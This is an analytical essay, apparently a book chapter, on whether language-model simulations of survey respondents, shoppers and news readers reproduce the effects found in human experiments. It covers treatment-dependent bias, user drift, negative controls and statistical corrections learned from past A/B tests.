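| I will understand the job | −0.61 | −0.39 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
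| Hiring is fair | −0.42 | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| The process finds top talent | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| The firm is sociable | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.59 | −0.09 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins recovered the first three effects, because these did not differ statistically significantly from the human effects. The chance of being hired looks like a clear case of constant bias, since the twins rated it about three quarters of a point too high whoever did the screening. For the other five statements, the twins significantly understated how much people disliked the algorithm.

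The last column makes the three successes less convincing. The twins hardly reacted to the algorithm on any statement, and they matched people only where people hardly reacted either. Twins that didn't react at all would have missed the first three human effects by 0.11, 0.11 and 0.07 points. Each miss is less than twice the standard error of its comparison (0.07, 0.06 and 0.04), so those twins would have passed the same test.

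The twins got the direction right for all eight statements, but their effects averaged a fifth the size of the human effects. For the statement on clear communication, the twins' average with the algorithm was within 0.02 points of people's, but the twins reproduced almost none of the algorithm's effect.

### Other treatments

The other studies show no common pattern of overstatement or understatement. The responses below are on seven-point scales, and each arrow runs from the control level to the treated level.

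| Treatment and response | People | Twins | Human effect | Twin effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a loss of control: feeling out of control | 2.81 → 3.12 | 2.79 → 3.79 | +0.31 | +1.00 |
| Recalling someone's kindness: gratitude | 5.19 → 6.00 | 4.34 → 5.67 | +0.81 | +1.33 |
| Recalling someone's kindness: optimism and empathy | 4.82 → 5.21 | 4.39 → 4.90 | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Imagining a puzzle under pressure: anxiety | 3.15 → 4.37 | 2.82 → 3.45 | +1.22 | +0.63 |
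| Imagining foot pain, not a headache: concern | 2.59 → 2.71 | 2.21 → 2.78 | +0.12 | +0.57 |

For optimism and empathy, the twins were about 0.4 points too low in the control arm and 0.3 too low in the treated arm, so most of the bias cancelled. For feeling out of control, the twins were almost exactly right in the control arm, but their effect was three times too large. The last two rows come from the same 1,001 people in the same study, yet the twins halved one effect and multiplied the other by almost five, so no single correction factor could fix both.

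A study of online advertising shows that digital twins can reproduce a large effect even when their ratings have a large bias. Participants rated how much one of six practices would violate their privacy, on a scale starting at 1. Moving from no adverts or tracking to adverts based on tracking across websites raised people's average from 1.74 to 5.47 and the twins' from 1.00 to 4.60. The effects, 3.73 and 3.60, are almost equal. But for adverts aimed at groups of similar users, the increase over no adverts was 2.92 points for people and only 1.71 for twins. In the three mildest conditions, every twin gave the lowest possible answer, so the twins could not reproduce the differences in how much people objected to those practices.

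In some studies, the twins reproduced published findings that the people they were modeled on did not. For example, earlier research had found that asking people to think about accuracy makes them less inclined to share false political news. In a test with entertainment news, the same request clearly strengthened the twins' preference for true over false headlines but had no detectable effect on the humans' preference.

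The same thing happened with default options. A well-known experiment found that more people agree to donate their organs when they are registered as donors unless they opt out. Peng and colleagues repeated it with the original wording and found no significant effect among people but a large one among twins. In the opt-out arm, 61% of people and 88% of twins chose to be donors. Judging by the overall averages, the two groups were probably within a few points of each other in the opt-in arm. In a slightly altered experiment on green electricity, people showed a clear default effect and the twins did not, although similar shares of both groups chose the green supplier overall. The team suspects that the organ donation study was in the model's training data.

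Experts predicted people's responses better than they predicted the twins'. The team told 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, the control level in five experiments and asked them to predict the treated level. The 95% confidence interval of their predictions contained the human effect in all five experiments but the twins' effect in only two. A researcher's sense of how people behave may therefore not help much in spotting treatments that twins will get wrong.

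### Why a correct average doesn't establish individual effects

Even if twins got every average effect right, they could still be wrong about who responds to the treatment. Suppose the council puts its congestion charge to a yes/no vote, and the letter raises support from 40% to 46%. The letter may have persuaded 6% of residents and put off nobody, or persuaded 26% and put off 20%. At the extreme, it persuaded 46% and put off all 40% who had supported the charge. In every case, an experiment would show 40% support without the letter and 46% with it.

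When twins answer both with and without the letter, their answers show which of them change their votes. If their totals match the residents' 40% and 46%, the average effect is right, but the experiment can't confirm that the letter would change the votes of the same residents, or even the same number of them. A larger sample wouldn't help, because each resident still votes either with the letter or without it, never both.

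One of the 19 studies comes closer to observing individual effects. Participants rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the opposing view, and rated their support again. People moved towards the opposing view by 6.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.8, while the twins moved by 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Some of the human variation is probably inconsistency between a person's two answers, which the study could not measure because it had no control group. People and twins also received slightly different instructions.

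Even so, the twins appear to miss most of the variation in how people respond. People with more extreme views moved slightly less than others, but twins with more extreme views moved slightly more. A campaign that used these twins to find persuadable voters would tend to target people with more extreme views, who were slightly harder to move.

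## Demand for forty products: when the treatment changes the simulated person

Even 500 survey answers leave most of a person's life out of the prompt, along with the shop or office where she makes her choice. The model has to make assumptions about these missing details, and if they differ between arms, its bias is unlikely to be the same in every arm. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Gui and Toubia found that changing a product's price in the prompt also changed the model's assumptions about the shopper, the product and rival brands.

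### Forty products at eleven prices

For each of 40 leading categories of packaged consumer goods, Gui and Toubia chose a top-selling product from Walmart's website, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26. Each product had 11 possible prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and kept 991. Each person saw all 40 products, each at one randomly drawn price, and said whether they would buy each one.

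OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then answered the same question. The prompt described a customer in a grocery store, gave the product and its current price, and asked for "purchase" or "not purchase". It did not mention an experiment. Gui and Toubia collected 50 answers for every product at every price, 22,000 in all.

As prices rose, people bought less, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and less only at higher prices, so their demand curve was an upside-down U. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, a price that is probably rare in the model's training data.

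At low prices, the simulation got even the direction of the effect wrong, so a supermarket relying on it would expect to sell more after raising those prices. A constant bias would not have caused this error, because it would have moved the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

### What else changed with the price

To find out what the model assumed, Gui and Toubia had it fill in blanks. They again gave it the product and its price, but now asked for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand, or the number of days until the product expired. All three increased with the product's price. In a longer prompt with blanks about the customer's life, her purchase history also varied with the price.

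These connections make sense in real shops. Expensive stores charge more for most things, and shops often mark down food that is about to expire. A model trained on text about such shops can treat a price as a clue to other details of the situation. In an experiment, a researcher draws the price at random, so it gives no information about those details.

Suppose each extra dollar on Coca-Cola lowers purchases by 8 percentage points, and each extra dollar on its rival raises them by 6. If the model assumes that the rival's price goes up by 50 cents for every dollar on Coca-Cola, simulated purchases fall by only 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5 points per dollar. Gui and Toubia give the general formula for a linear demand curve:

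estimated slope = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D),

where D is the price, β is its true effect and U is everything else that influences the purchase. Random prices make the covariance zero among people, but not in the simulation.

Assumptions about rivals would flatten the demand curve. The assumption about expiry dates might explain why the curve rises at first, since a very cheap carton of milk may be about to go off. This is only a guess, because Gui and Toubia did not isolate which assumption bends the curve, and a model may fill in a blank with one number in one prompt but rely on a different number in another.

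Random assignment works in human experiments because shoppers already have their incomes and habits when they are assigned a price. A model generates a simulated shopper from a prompt that already contains the price. Using the same profile in every arm fixes only the traits the profile states, so the others can still vary with the price.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the task with the larger GPT-4o, asked it to reason step by step, and got the same upside-down U. The model's written reasoning often described a price of zero as a pricing error, and the simulated shopper declined to buy. This mistake differs from imagining another kind of shop. It could explain the hump that remains without the zero price only if low prices, such as $3.19 for 16 Duracell batteries, also seemed suspicious.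 Under either explanation, the bias depends on the price.

Part of the gap may also come from a difference in procedure, which Gui and Toubia acknowledge. Each person answered 40 questions, while GPT-4o-mini answered each question in a fresh session. Someone who has just seen free beer followed by ramen at double the usual price will probably realise that the prices are artificial, but the model had no such hint.

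### Adding facts to the prompt

One remedy is to state whatever the model would otherwise guess. Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 shoppers for each product, with details such as age, income, occupation and household size, then asked each shopper about every price, which kept the stated details fixed as the price changed. The demand curve moved closer to the human one but still did not match it, perhaps because a shopper's age and income reveal little about the shop.

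They therefore fixed the rival's price too. For Coca-Cola, they set it at $8.26, which was also Coca-Cola's regular price. Every simulated shopper now bought at or below $8.26, and none bought above it. According to this simulation, the shop could raise the price from $6.61 to $8.26 without losing any customers, but would lose all of them at $9.91.

Real shoppers often don't know what the rival brand costs, and mentioning its price can lead them to give it too much weight, a bias psychologists call focalism. Researchers who study people can usually avoid this by recording such facts separately and adjusting for them in the analysis. In a simulation, the prompt has to state the fact before the shopper decides, so correcting one bias that depends on the product's price can introduce another.

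More detail is therefore not always better, and a researcher would need human answers at several prices to know how much to include. Simulating many shops with different rival prices could smooth the step, but Gui and Toubia point out that the result would no longer describe any particular shop.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. When a researcher tells a model that Coca-Cola costs $12 and asks whether the customer would buy it, the question could be about what shoppers do when a researcher sets the price to $12, or P(purchase | do(price = 12)) in causal notation. It could also be about what they do in places where the price happens to be $12, or P(purchase | price = 12). The answers differ because shops that charge $12 differ from other shops in more than price. A model that receives identical text for both questions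 must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong, however advanced it is.

The proof shows that no model can answer both questions correctly from one prompt, but not that every simulation with an ambiguous prompt is biased. A model that always treated the prompt as describing an experiment would be wrong only about the second question, which an experimenter doesn't ask.

The prompts so far were blinded, meaning they hid the experimental design, as researchers usually do with human participants to stop them from acting as they think the researcher wants. An unblinded prompt reveals the design. In the simplest version, Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to act as an expert on consumer behaviour, described the sample and the random prices, and asked what share of people would buy at each price. Its predicted demand still differed from human demand but was closer than with the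 other remedies they had tried. In this version, though, the model is forecasting a result, as the models in Vivalt's study did, rather than playing a shopper.

The forecasts also depended on which prices the prompt listed. The predicted demand changed when Gui and Toubia split the experiment into one covering prices up to the regular price and another covering higher prices. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore the range did not solve this. Two other OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were more consistent.

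Fine-tuning (further training on relevant data) does not remove the ambiguity by itself. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an experiment that randomised Coca-Cola's price, using blinded prompts. The model may predict Coca-Cola purchases well, but the experiment has already measured those. It may still mispredict the effect of changing Pepsi's price, because the prompts did not specify which price was randomised. Gui and Toubia therefore recommend combining fine-tuning with prompts that describe the experimental design.

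Kong and colleagues kept the simulated shopper and added a short description of the experiment to each prompt. GPT-4o's demand now fell steadily, from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest, and in its reasoning it treated a zero price as a real giveaway. They count this as a successful replication, mainly because the curve slopes down as the human one does. But a model told that researchers are varying the price could produce a downward slope from textbook economics alone. A shop choosing a price also needs to know how steep the curve is.

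Unblinding can also remove part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure. When a shop raises the price of a wine, some customers conclude that the wine is better, and the shop wants to measure their reaction too. A simulated customer told that a researcher picked the price at random has no reason to draw that conclusion. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises a similar concern, that unblinding may restore a plausible demand curve while changing the psychological process behind it.

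### Splitting the simulated effect in two

*The Illusion of Intervention*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, extends the argument from prices to any treatment. In a human experiment, a person already has all her attributes before she receives the treatment. In a simulated one, the prompt gives the treatment and a few attributes, and the model then fills in the rest. The treatment can therefore change facts about the person that should predate it. The researchers call this user drift.

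In this made-up example, a shop wants to know how raising the price of a bag of coffee from $5 to $8 would affect purchases. Half of its customers are well off. At $5, 80% of the well-off customers and 60% of the others buy the coffee. At $8, 70% and 30% do. The share of all customers who buy it falls from 70% to 50%, so the true effect is −20 percentage points.

Suppose a language model gets all four percentages right but simulates richer shoppers when the price is higher. At $5, 30% of its shoppers are well off, and at $8, 70% are. Simulated purchases are then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66% at $5 and 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58% at $8. The simulated effect is −8 points, less than half the true one, so the shop would underestimate how many customers it would lose. Comparing the simulation with current sales would reveal little of this error, because the simulated level at $5 is only 4 points too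 low.

The next table shows how each of the two imagined populations would respond to each price.

| | Buy at $5 | Buy at $8 | Effect of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoppers imagined at $5 (30% well off) | 66% | 42% | −24 |
| Shoppers imagined at $8 (70% well off) | 74% | 58% | −16 |
| Difference due to richer shoppers | +8 | +16 | |

The simulation compares the 66% with the 58%. For a fixed set of shoppers, the price increase has an effect of −24 or −16 points, and the average of these is the true effect, −20. At a fixed price, having richer shoppers raises purchases by 8 or 16 points, or 12 on average. This average is the selection term, δ, and

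simulated effect = causal effect + δ,

which here is −8 = −20 + 12. To write δ in general, let μ(a, b) be the average response to arm a of the people the model imagines in arm b, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control. Then

δ = ½ × {[μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]}.

The causal effect in this formula is the effect on an equal mix of the two imagined populations. In the example, half of that mix is well off, the same share as among the shop's real customers. The level bias is −4 points at $5 and +8 at $8, so δ accounts for the entire 12-point difference.

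Drift can shrink an effect, exaggerate it, or create one where none exists. If price had no effect on either kind of customer, purchases in this simulation would still rise from 66% to 74% because the shoppers at $8 are richer. Some of the effects that appeared in Cui's models but not in people could have arisen this way.

### Checking attributes the treatment cannot change

Researchers can't observe everything a model assumes about a simulated person, but they can ask that person about some of it. One thing to ask about is a negative control outcome, an attribute that the treatment could not change in a real experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* borrows this idea from epidemiology. For example, the price of coffee doesn't change a customer's income, so if the simulated customers report higher incomes at $8 than at $5, the two arms contain different people.

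The researchers measure the gap with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(z | treatment) − P(z | control)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both arms and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In the coffee example, the share of well-off shoppers goes from 30% to 70%, so the distance is 0.4.

They tried this check on six models in three settings. In the first, simulated Americans with a stated age and sex read an argument either that border security should be a top concern or that immigrants help the economy and that reform matters more than enforcement. The outcome was whether the simulated person considered reducing illegal immigration a high priority. The negative controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and the priority they gave to five other issues.

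In the other two settings, an AI assistant praised or criticized one of five books or one of five films, and the simulated user then rated how likely she was to read or watch it. For most models, the researchers ran each of 100 simulated people through both arms 30 times. For Gemini 3 Flash, computing costs limited them to 10 people and 5 runs.

The reported attributes differed substantially between the arms in most cases. In the film setting, two of the smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, drifted very little. The researchers suspect that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a whole person from a few clues. But Gemma 3 4B drifted the most in the immigration survey, which doesn't fit that explanation.

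Some of the measured distance is due to chance. If a simulated person answers yes or no with equal probability, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per arm and about 0.25 with 5, even without any drift. Running the same person twice in the same arm would measure this noise, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) calls such a comparison a precondition for interpreting any difference between arms.

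To reduce drift, the researchers asked each simulated person for further attributes in both arms, after she had seen that arm's treatment. They then picked one of the two sets of answers at random and added it to her profile in both arms. They added two attributes at a time and repeated the experiment after each addition. They started with region, income, education and marital status, then added religion and religious attendance, and finally 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as how often the person worries about crime in her neighbourhood.

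In the immigration survey, drift rose at first for several models as the researchers added the general demographic facts. It fell once they added religion and fell further with the targeted questions. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then levelled off. In the book and film settings, the remedy worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

Many simulations, including those of the climate experiment, describe people largely by demographic facts like the ones that made drift worse here, so there is reason to run the check on an ordinary silicon sample too. But the study had no human experiment for comparison, so it can't show whether the simulated effects became more accurate as they became more stable.

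A failed check can also be a false alarm. One of the negative controls in the immigration survey was the priority people give to dealing with terrorism. A statement that cites national security might change real people's answers to that question, so a difference between the arms could be a real effect rather than drift. Race and citizenship don't have this problem because reading a statement can't change them.

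### What a passed check leaves open

Simulated people who report the same race and party in both arms may still differ in something nobody asked about. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* requires a control to share the hidden causes that could bias the outcome. Race would be a poor control for Gui and Toubia's experiment because many of the assumptions that changed were about the product and its rivals. Another methods paper, *Negative controls*, notes that two biases can also cancel out within a control, which hides both.

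A model can also report an attribute correctly and then make choices that don't fit it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's personal traits, rather than a message or a price, and looked at unrelated choices. In some cases they changed her attitude to risk and looked at choices such as the colour of a phone case. In others they changed her time preference, roughly how patient she is, and looked at choices about sound. They ran 477 cases on five open-weight models. When the prompt stated a preference on the unrelated matter, the choice stayed stable in at least 96% of cases. When the prompt said the user had no such preference, the choice still shifted with the trait in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model.

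In a simulated choice between investment funds, Ren and colleagues found that adding irrelevant colour labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. A check based on self-reports would have missed this, because the models correctly reported, when asked, that the user had no colour preference. The researchers also found that blocking the model's access to the risk description while it weighed the options removed most of the drift but weakened the intended effect of risk attitude.

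Even a perfectly stable population can react wrongly to the treatment. In the notation used earlier for human and simulated levels,

S₁ − S₀ = (H₁ − H₀) + R + δ,

where R is the error that would remain if the simulated people were the same in both arms. Negative controls can detect δ but provide no information about R. Suppose exactly half of the simulated coffee buyers are well off at both prices, but the model has purchases falling only from 80% to 75% among them and from 60% to 55% among the others. The distance for income is zero, and the simulated effect is −5 points instead of −20.

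Gemini 3 Flash may be a real example. In the immigration survey, its estimated effect started near zero and settled at zero as the researchers added attributes. They think this is most likely because its developers trained it to stay neutral on sensitive topics. Such training would suppress the response to either statement, no matter how stable the simulated population was.

Kong and colleagues also tested a crowdfunding game in which inventors can promise investors a bonus if a project fails to get funded. Among people, good inventions got funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, even after the researchers described both arms in the prompt. The effect matched the human direction only when they also told the model to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs.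 Stronger models such as GPT-5 often needed less guidance.

Kong and colleagues derived such instructions from the theory behind each experiment. They acknowledge that this won't work for a new experiment, whose purpose is to test the theory, and suggest starting from pilot studies in which people think aloud.

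## Headline tests on a news site: understated effects and correction from past experiments

A company that has already run many experiments can compare past simulated answers with human ones and use the difference to correct new simulated answers, so it doesn't have to find a prompt that removes the bias. Researchers at Spotify tried this on headline tests from a news site, where the uncorrected simulation showed less than half of the human effect.

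### Questions and statements

The site, Upworthy, wrote several headlines for each article, showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks. It ran 32,487 tests of headlines and images between January 2013 and April 2015, and the results are now public. Visitors saw the headline, and sometimes an image, but not the article (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, *LOLA*, 2024). In one example from *LOLA*, a headline about New York's last chance to protect its water supply got clicks on 0.56% of its views, while a headline for the same article about Yoko Ono's role in stopping fracking got clicks on 1.24%.

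Spotify's researchers excluded tests from a period when the randomisation was faulty and kept the two most-viewed headlines from each remaining test, leaving 3,603 pairs, typically with about 3,200 views per headline. The treatment was phrasing the headline as a question. The human effect comes from the 417 pairs in which only one headline was a question. Because the two headlines may also differ in length or in how much they reveal, the estimate is the effect of the whole headline rather than of the question mark alone.

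The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predict the click rate of each headline separately. In the prompt, they explained that Upworthy's readers came mostly from Facebook and asked for the click rate of a typical Facebook user of the time, in hundredths of a percentage point, so an answer of 80 meant 0.80%. They collected ten answers per headline. GPT-4o-mini therefore estimated the level in each arm directly instead of simulating individual readers.

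Adding personas might not have helped. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compares a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on the same archive. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reports that the panel ranked the headlines less accurately than the single reader.

### Why a constant bias can't explain the result

In Upworthy's headline tests, headlines phrased as questions got 116 fewer clicks per 100,000 views than the headlines they were paired with. The average click rate was about 1.35%, so this was a drop of roughly 9%. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a drop of 45 clicks per 100,000 views, or 39% of the effect on human readers.

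A bias that was the same in both arms, however large, would have left the difference at 116. The bias must therefore have favoured questions by about 71 clicks.

GPT-4o-mini may have understated this effect because it shrank all differences between headlines to about 39% of their true size, which would be a slope error, or because it specifically underestimates how much questions reduce clicks. Jung and An found evidence of the second problem in newer models, which they tested on 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more popular headline in 72.1% of pairs but recovered less than half of the disadvantage of questions, which is less than its overall accuracy would predict. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, even favoured questions. If GPT-4o-mini has the same problem, multiplying all of its effects by one factor would still make questions seem too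 effective compared with other treatments.

The Spotify team suggests that random variation in the model's answers explains the shortfall. But random errors that average zero make the raw difference between two arms less precise but do not shrink it on average. They do cause a shortfall when researchers use the answers to learn a correction, as explained below.

### Learning the correction

The correction is a function f that converts a simulated outcome into the human outcome that usually went with it in past experiments. Let Y be the human outcome, Ŷ the simulated one, and X other known facts, such as the length of the headline. Then

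f(ŷ, x) = E[Y | Ŷ = ŷ, X = x] in the past experiments.

To correct a new simulated experiment, researchers apply f to every simulated outcome, average the results within each arm, and subtract the control average from the treatment average.

This example uses made-up numbers and no X. In past tests, headlines with a simulated click rate of 2% had a real rate of 0.8%, those at 3% had a real rate of 1.2%, and those at 4% had a real rate of 2.0%. In a new simulated experiment, the control headlines are split evenly between 3% and 4%, and the treated headlines are split evenly between 2% and 3%.

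| | Simulated | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control level | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Treated level | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Effect, in percentage points | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Subtracting a constant from both simulated levels would have left the effect at −1.0. Dividing by a common factor wouldn't work in general either, because a simulated fall from 4% to 3% corresponds to 0.8 points among people, while a simulated fall from 3% to 2% corresponds to only 0.4. The correction doesn't require the simulated answers to have the right level or scale. It could even use a model whose levels rose when people's fell, since f would then slope downwards and reverse the sign of the effect.

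### Surrogacy and comparability

The corrected effect equals the human one under two assumptions. The first is surrogacy:

Y ⊥ Z | Ŷ, X,

where Z is the arm and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know a headline's simulated click rate and the other facts in X, learning whether it is a question must tell us nothing more about its real click rate.

Suppose this fails in the example because the treated headlines are questions, and questions have a click rate 0.2 points lower than past headlines with the same simulated rate. The real treated rate is then 0.8% instead of 1.0%, so the true effect is −0.8 points and the corrected estimate of −0.6 understates it. Jung and An's results suggest this could realistically happen, because a model that underestimates the disadvantage of questions will give some of them the same predicted rate as more popular statements.

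The second assumption is comparability:

Y ⊥ P | Ŷ, X,

where P shows whether an observation comes from the past experiments or the new one. The relation between simulated and human outcomes must not have changed. If readers have grown tired of the site and now click half as often at every simulated rate, the true levels are 0.8% and 0.5%, and the effect is −0.3 points. The past experiments must also cover the simulated values that occur in the new one. If the new experiment contains a headline with a simulated rate of 6%, the past tests in the example don't show what that means for people.

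The proof takes one arm at a time. Because the new experiment would assign people at random, the average human outcome in arm z is E[Y | Z = z, P = 1], where P = 1 means the new experiment. We can calculate this average by first averaging over cases with the same Ŷ and X, and then over the values of Ŷ and X that occur in the arm:

E[Y | Z = z, P = 1] = E[ E(Y | Ŷ, X, Z = z, P = 1) | Z = z, P = 1 ].

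Surrogacy lets us drop Z from the inner average, and comparability lets us replace it with the one from past experiments, which is f. This leaves

E[Y | Z = z, P = 1] = E[ f(Ŷ, X) | Z = z, P = 1 ].

The right-hand side contains no human outcomes from the new experiment, so researchers can calculate it from the simulation. Subtracting the control arm's value from the treated arm's value gives the treatment effect.

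These assumptions are weaker than requiring simulated answers to have the same distribution as human ones, and estimating the average effect requires even less. If readers' click rates had fallen by 0.3 points at every simulated rate, both corrected levels would be 0.3 points too high, but the effect would still be −0.6. The errors that remain after the correction cancel when we subtract one level from the other, as in the original cancellation argument.

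### How much of the gap closed

Spotify's researchers learned f with ordinary linear regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The last two methods combine many decision trees and can learn curved relationships. For X, the researchers used the length of the headline, the calendar week and the number of headlines in the test. They learned each function on four-fifths of the tests and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth so that every test had a corrected prediction.

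| | Effect, clicks per 100,000 views | Share of human effect | Gap to human effect, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | −116 | 100% | |
| Raw simulation | −45 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear regression | −56 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −79 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −72 | 62% | 1.4 |

The team concludes that the two tree-based methods closed the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. This seems generous to me, since the corrected effects are still about a third too small and the correction removed only about two-fifths to a half of the original gap. The corrected estimates are also less precise than the raw one, with standard errors of 22 to 24 clicks instead of 12, which makes any remaining difference harder to distinguish from chance.

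This evaluation also covers only one treatment effect, that of phrasing a headline as a question. Each time the researchers corrected one fifth of the tests, they had learned the correction, f, from the other four-fifths, which also contained question headlines. A harder evaluation would be to learn f from tests without question headlines and then check whether it recovers their effect.

Past experiments can improve predictions more if a model learns from the headlines themselves rather than from one predicted number per headline. Jung and An trained Qwen3-8B on the clicks from tests before October 2014 and evaluated it on later ones. It picked the more popular headline in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 53.7% before training. A version with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, well above Opus 5.5 without such training. The trained models also reproduced the disadvantage of question headlines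 almost exactly. These results cover only pairs with a clear winner, which about two-thirds of the later experiments had. Still, they suggest that the training corrected a bias specific to one treatment.

### Averaging repeated answers

Randomness in a model's answers weakens the correction. Some headlines get high predictions because the model consistently rates them highly, and others get them by chance. The second group has ordinary click rates, which lowers the average click rate among headlines with high predictions. Similarly, headlines that get low predictions by chance raise the average click rate among headlines with low predictions. The function learned from past experiments is therefore too flat, and applying it shrinks the estimated difference between the arms.

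With a linear correction, the estimate recovers on average only a fraction R of the effect it would otherwise give:

R = V / (V + σ²/K).

V is how much the model's long-run average answer varies between headlines with the same X, σ² is how much its answers to the same headline vary, and K is the number of answers averaged per headline. If V and σ² are equal, using one answer recovers half of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 91%. In artificial data with deliberately noisy answers and a true effect of 0.30, the team's corrected estimate was about 0.02 with one answer and 0.28 with 200.

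Averaging can also help with surrogacy. If people's clicks depend on the appeal that the model's average answer measures, a single noisy answer misses part of that appeal, and the treatment may still carry information about the missing part. But averaging can't remove a consistent preference for questions, because the average includes that preference.

On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few answers, but it wasn't steady. The gradient-boosted estimate was a loss of about 100 clicks with five answers per headline but only 72 with ten, so chance probably still affects the results.

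### Two checks on past data

Surrogacy implies that the corrected predictions should match human outcomes on average in each arm of past experiments that were not used to learn f. Spotify's researchers split the 417 tests by date, learned f on the first 333 and checked it on the last 84. The linear correction failed this test because it underestimated the later click rates by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. The random forest and the gradient-boosted trees passed, with errors of less than 0.1 percentage points, within 1.6 standard errors.

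This version of the test measures the wrong error for treatment effects because it pools the two arms. The linear correction may have failed only because click rates changed over time, which would shift both arms and cancel out of the effect. A correction that is 0.1 points too high for questions and 0.1 too low for statements could pass, although its effect would be wrong by 0.2 points, more than the whole effect of a question. The researchers acknowledge that the test checks levels. It would be more informative to compare the average errors in the two arms, as the gaps in the table above do.

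The second check asks how wrong the effect could be when past and new experiments overlap only partly. If no outcome is larger than B in absolute value, then

|Δ₁ − Δ₀| ≤ 2B × (TVD₀ + TVD₁),

where Δ₀ and Δ₁ are the corrected effects in the past and new data. TVD₀ and TVD₁ are the total variation distances, the measure used earlier to detect drift, between the two sets of simulated outcomes and covariates in the control and treated arms.

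For the early and late Upworthy tests, the distances were 0.83 and 0.82. With B = 1, the bound is 3.3, or 330 percentage points, although two click rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Even if no headline's click rate could exceed 5%, the bound would still be about 16 points, more than a hundred times the effect of a question. The actual discrepancy was at most 0.013 points. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible f and includes every difference between the periods, even shifts that affect both arms equally. A company therefore can't use it to judge whether a particular correction is safe.

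### Amazon's simulated marketing tests

The simulated effect was too small in the Upworthy study, but Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, found simulated effects that were too large at Amazon. They used a general-purpose model to replay 67 past comparisons of marketing material. For each comparison, the model played 1,000 customers from the original test, based on profiles of their behaviour. Each simulated customer saw both versions and either clicked or didn't.

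Their framework for validating such simulations splits the error into two parts:

total error = (effect if every customer in the test were simulated − true effect) + (effect among the 1,000 − effect if every customer were simulated).

Simulating more customers reduces only the second part. Showing both versions to the same simulated customers also reduces it, and made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller. The first part includes everything the model gets wrong about people, such as a customer's mood or current intentions, which a profile doesn't contain.

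On average, the simulated effects differed from the measured ones by 8.9 percentage points of relative change in the click rate, several times the size of a typical effect. One plausible reason for the contrast with Upworthy is that Amazon's model chose for each customer, while GPT-4o-mini estimated a rate for a whole audience and had approximate information about the site and period.

The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the comparisons. Hut and Masoero read this kind of agreement as a sign of modest directional accuracy in the conference version of their paper, but withdrew that interpretation in a revision. Most of the measured effects were positive, so always predicting a gain would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation also tended to predict gains.

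The measured effects were noisy too. If Amazon had run each test twice, the two results would have agreed in direction only 69% of the time. So even someone who knew the true direction of every effect would have matched the measured direction at most about 81% of the time. With 67 comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a score of 70% reflects any knowledge of individual treatments.

### A correction from before the test

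Hut and Masoero also corrected the simulation for 16 of the tests without using any past treatments. They first simulated the period before each test, when every customer saw the old version. They then used the real clicks from that period to learn a function that predicts real clicks from simulated ones, and applied it to both arms of the simulated test. After removing the noise in the human results, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, which makes the typical error roughly nine times smaller.

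This is surprising, because data from the control condition can't show how people will respond to a treatment. A made-up example suggests an explanation. Suppose that, before the test, 2.5% of the customers whose simulated versions clicked also clicked in reality, compared with 2.0% of those whose simulated versions didn't. If the new banner raises simulated clicks from 40% to 50%, the corrected effect is

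(2.5% − 2.0%) × 10 percentage points = 0.05 percentage points.

The correction shrinks the effect by a factor of 200 because the simulation poorly predicts which customers click. The factor would be the same whether the banner worked well or not at all. When most real effects are small and the simulated ones are far too large, almost any strong shrinkage reduces the error. Hut and Masoero don't compare their result with predicting no effect for every test, so we can't tell how much information the corrected simulation gave about the individual banners.

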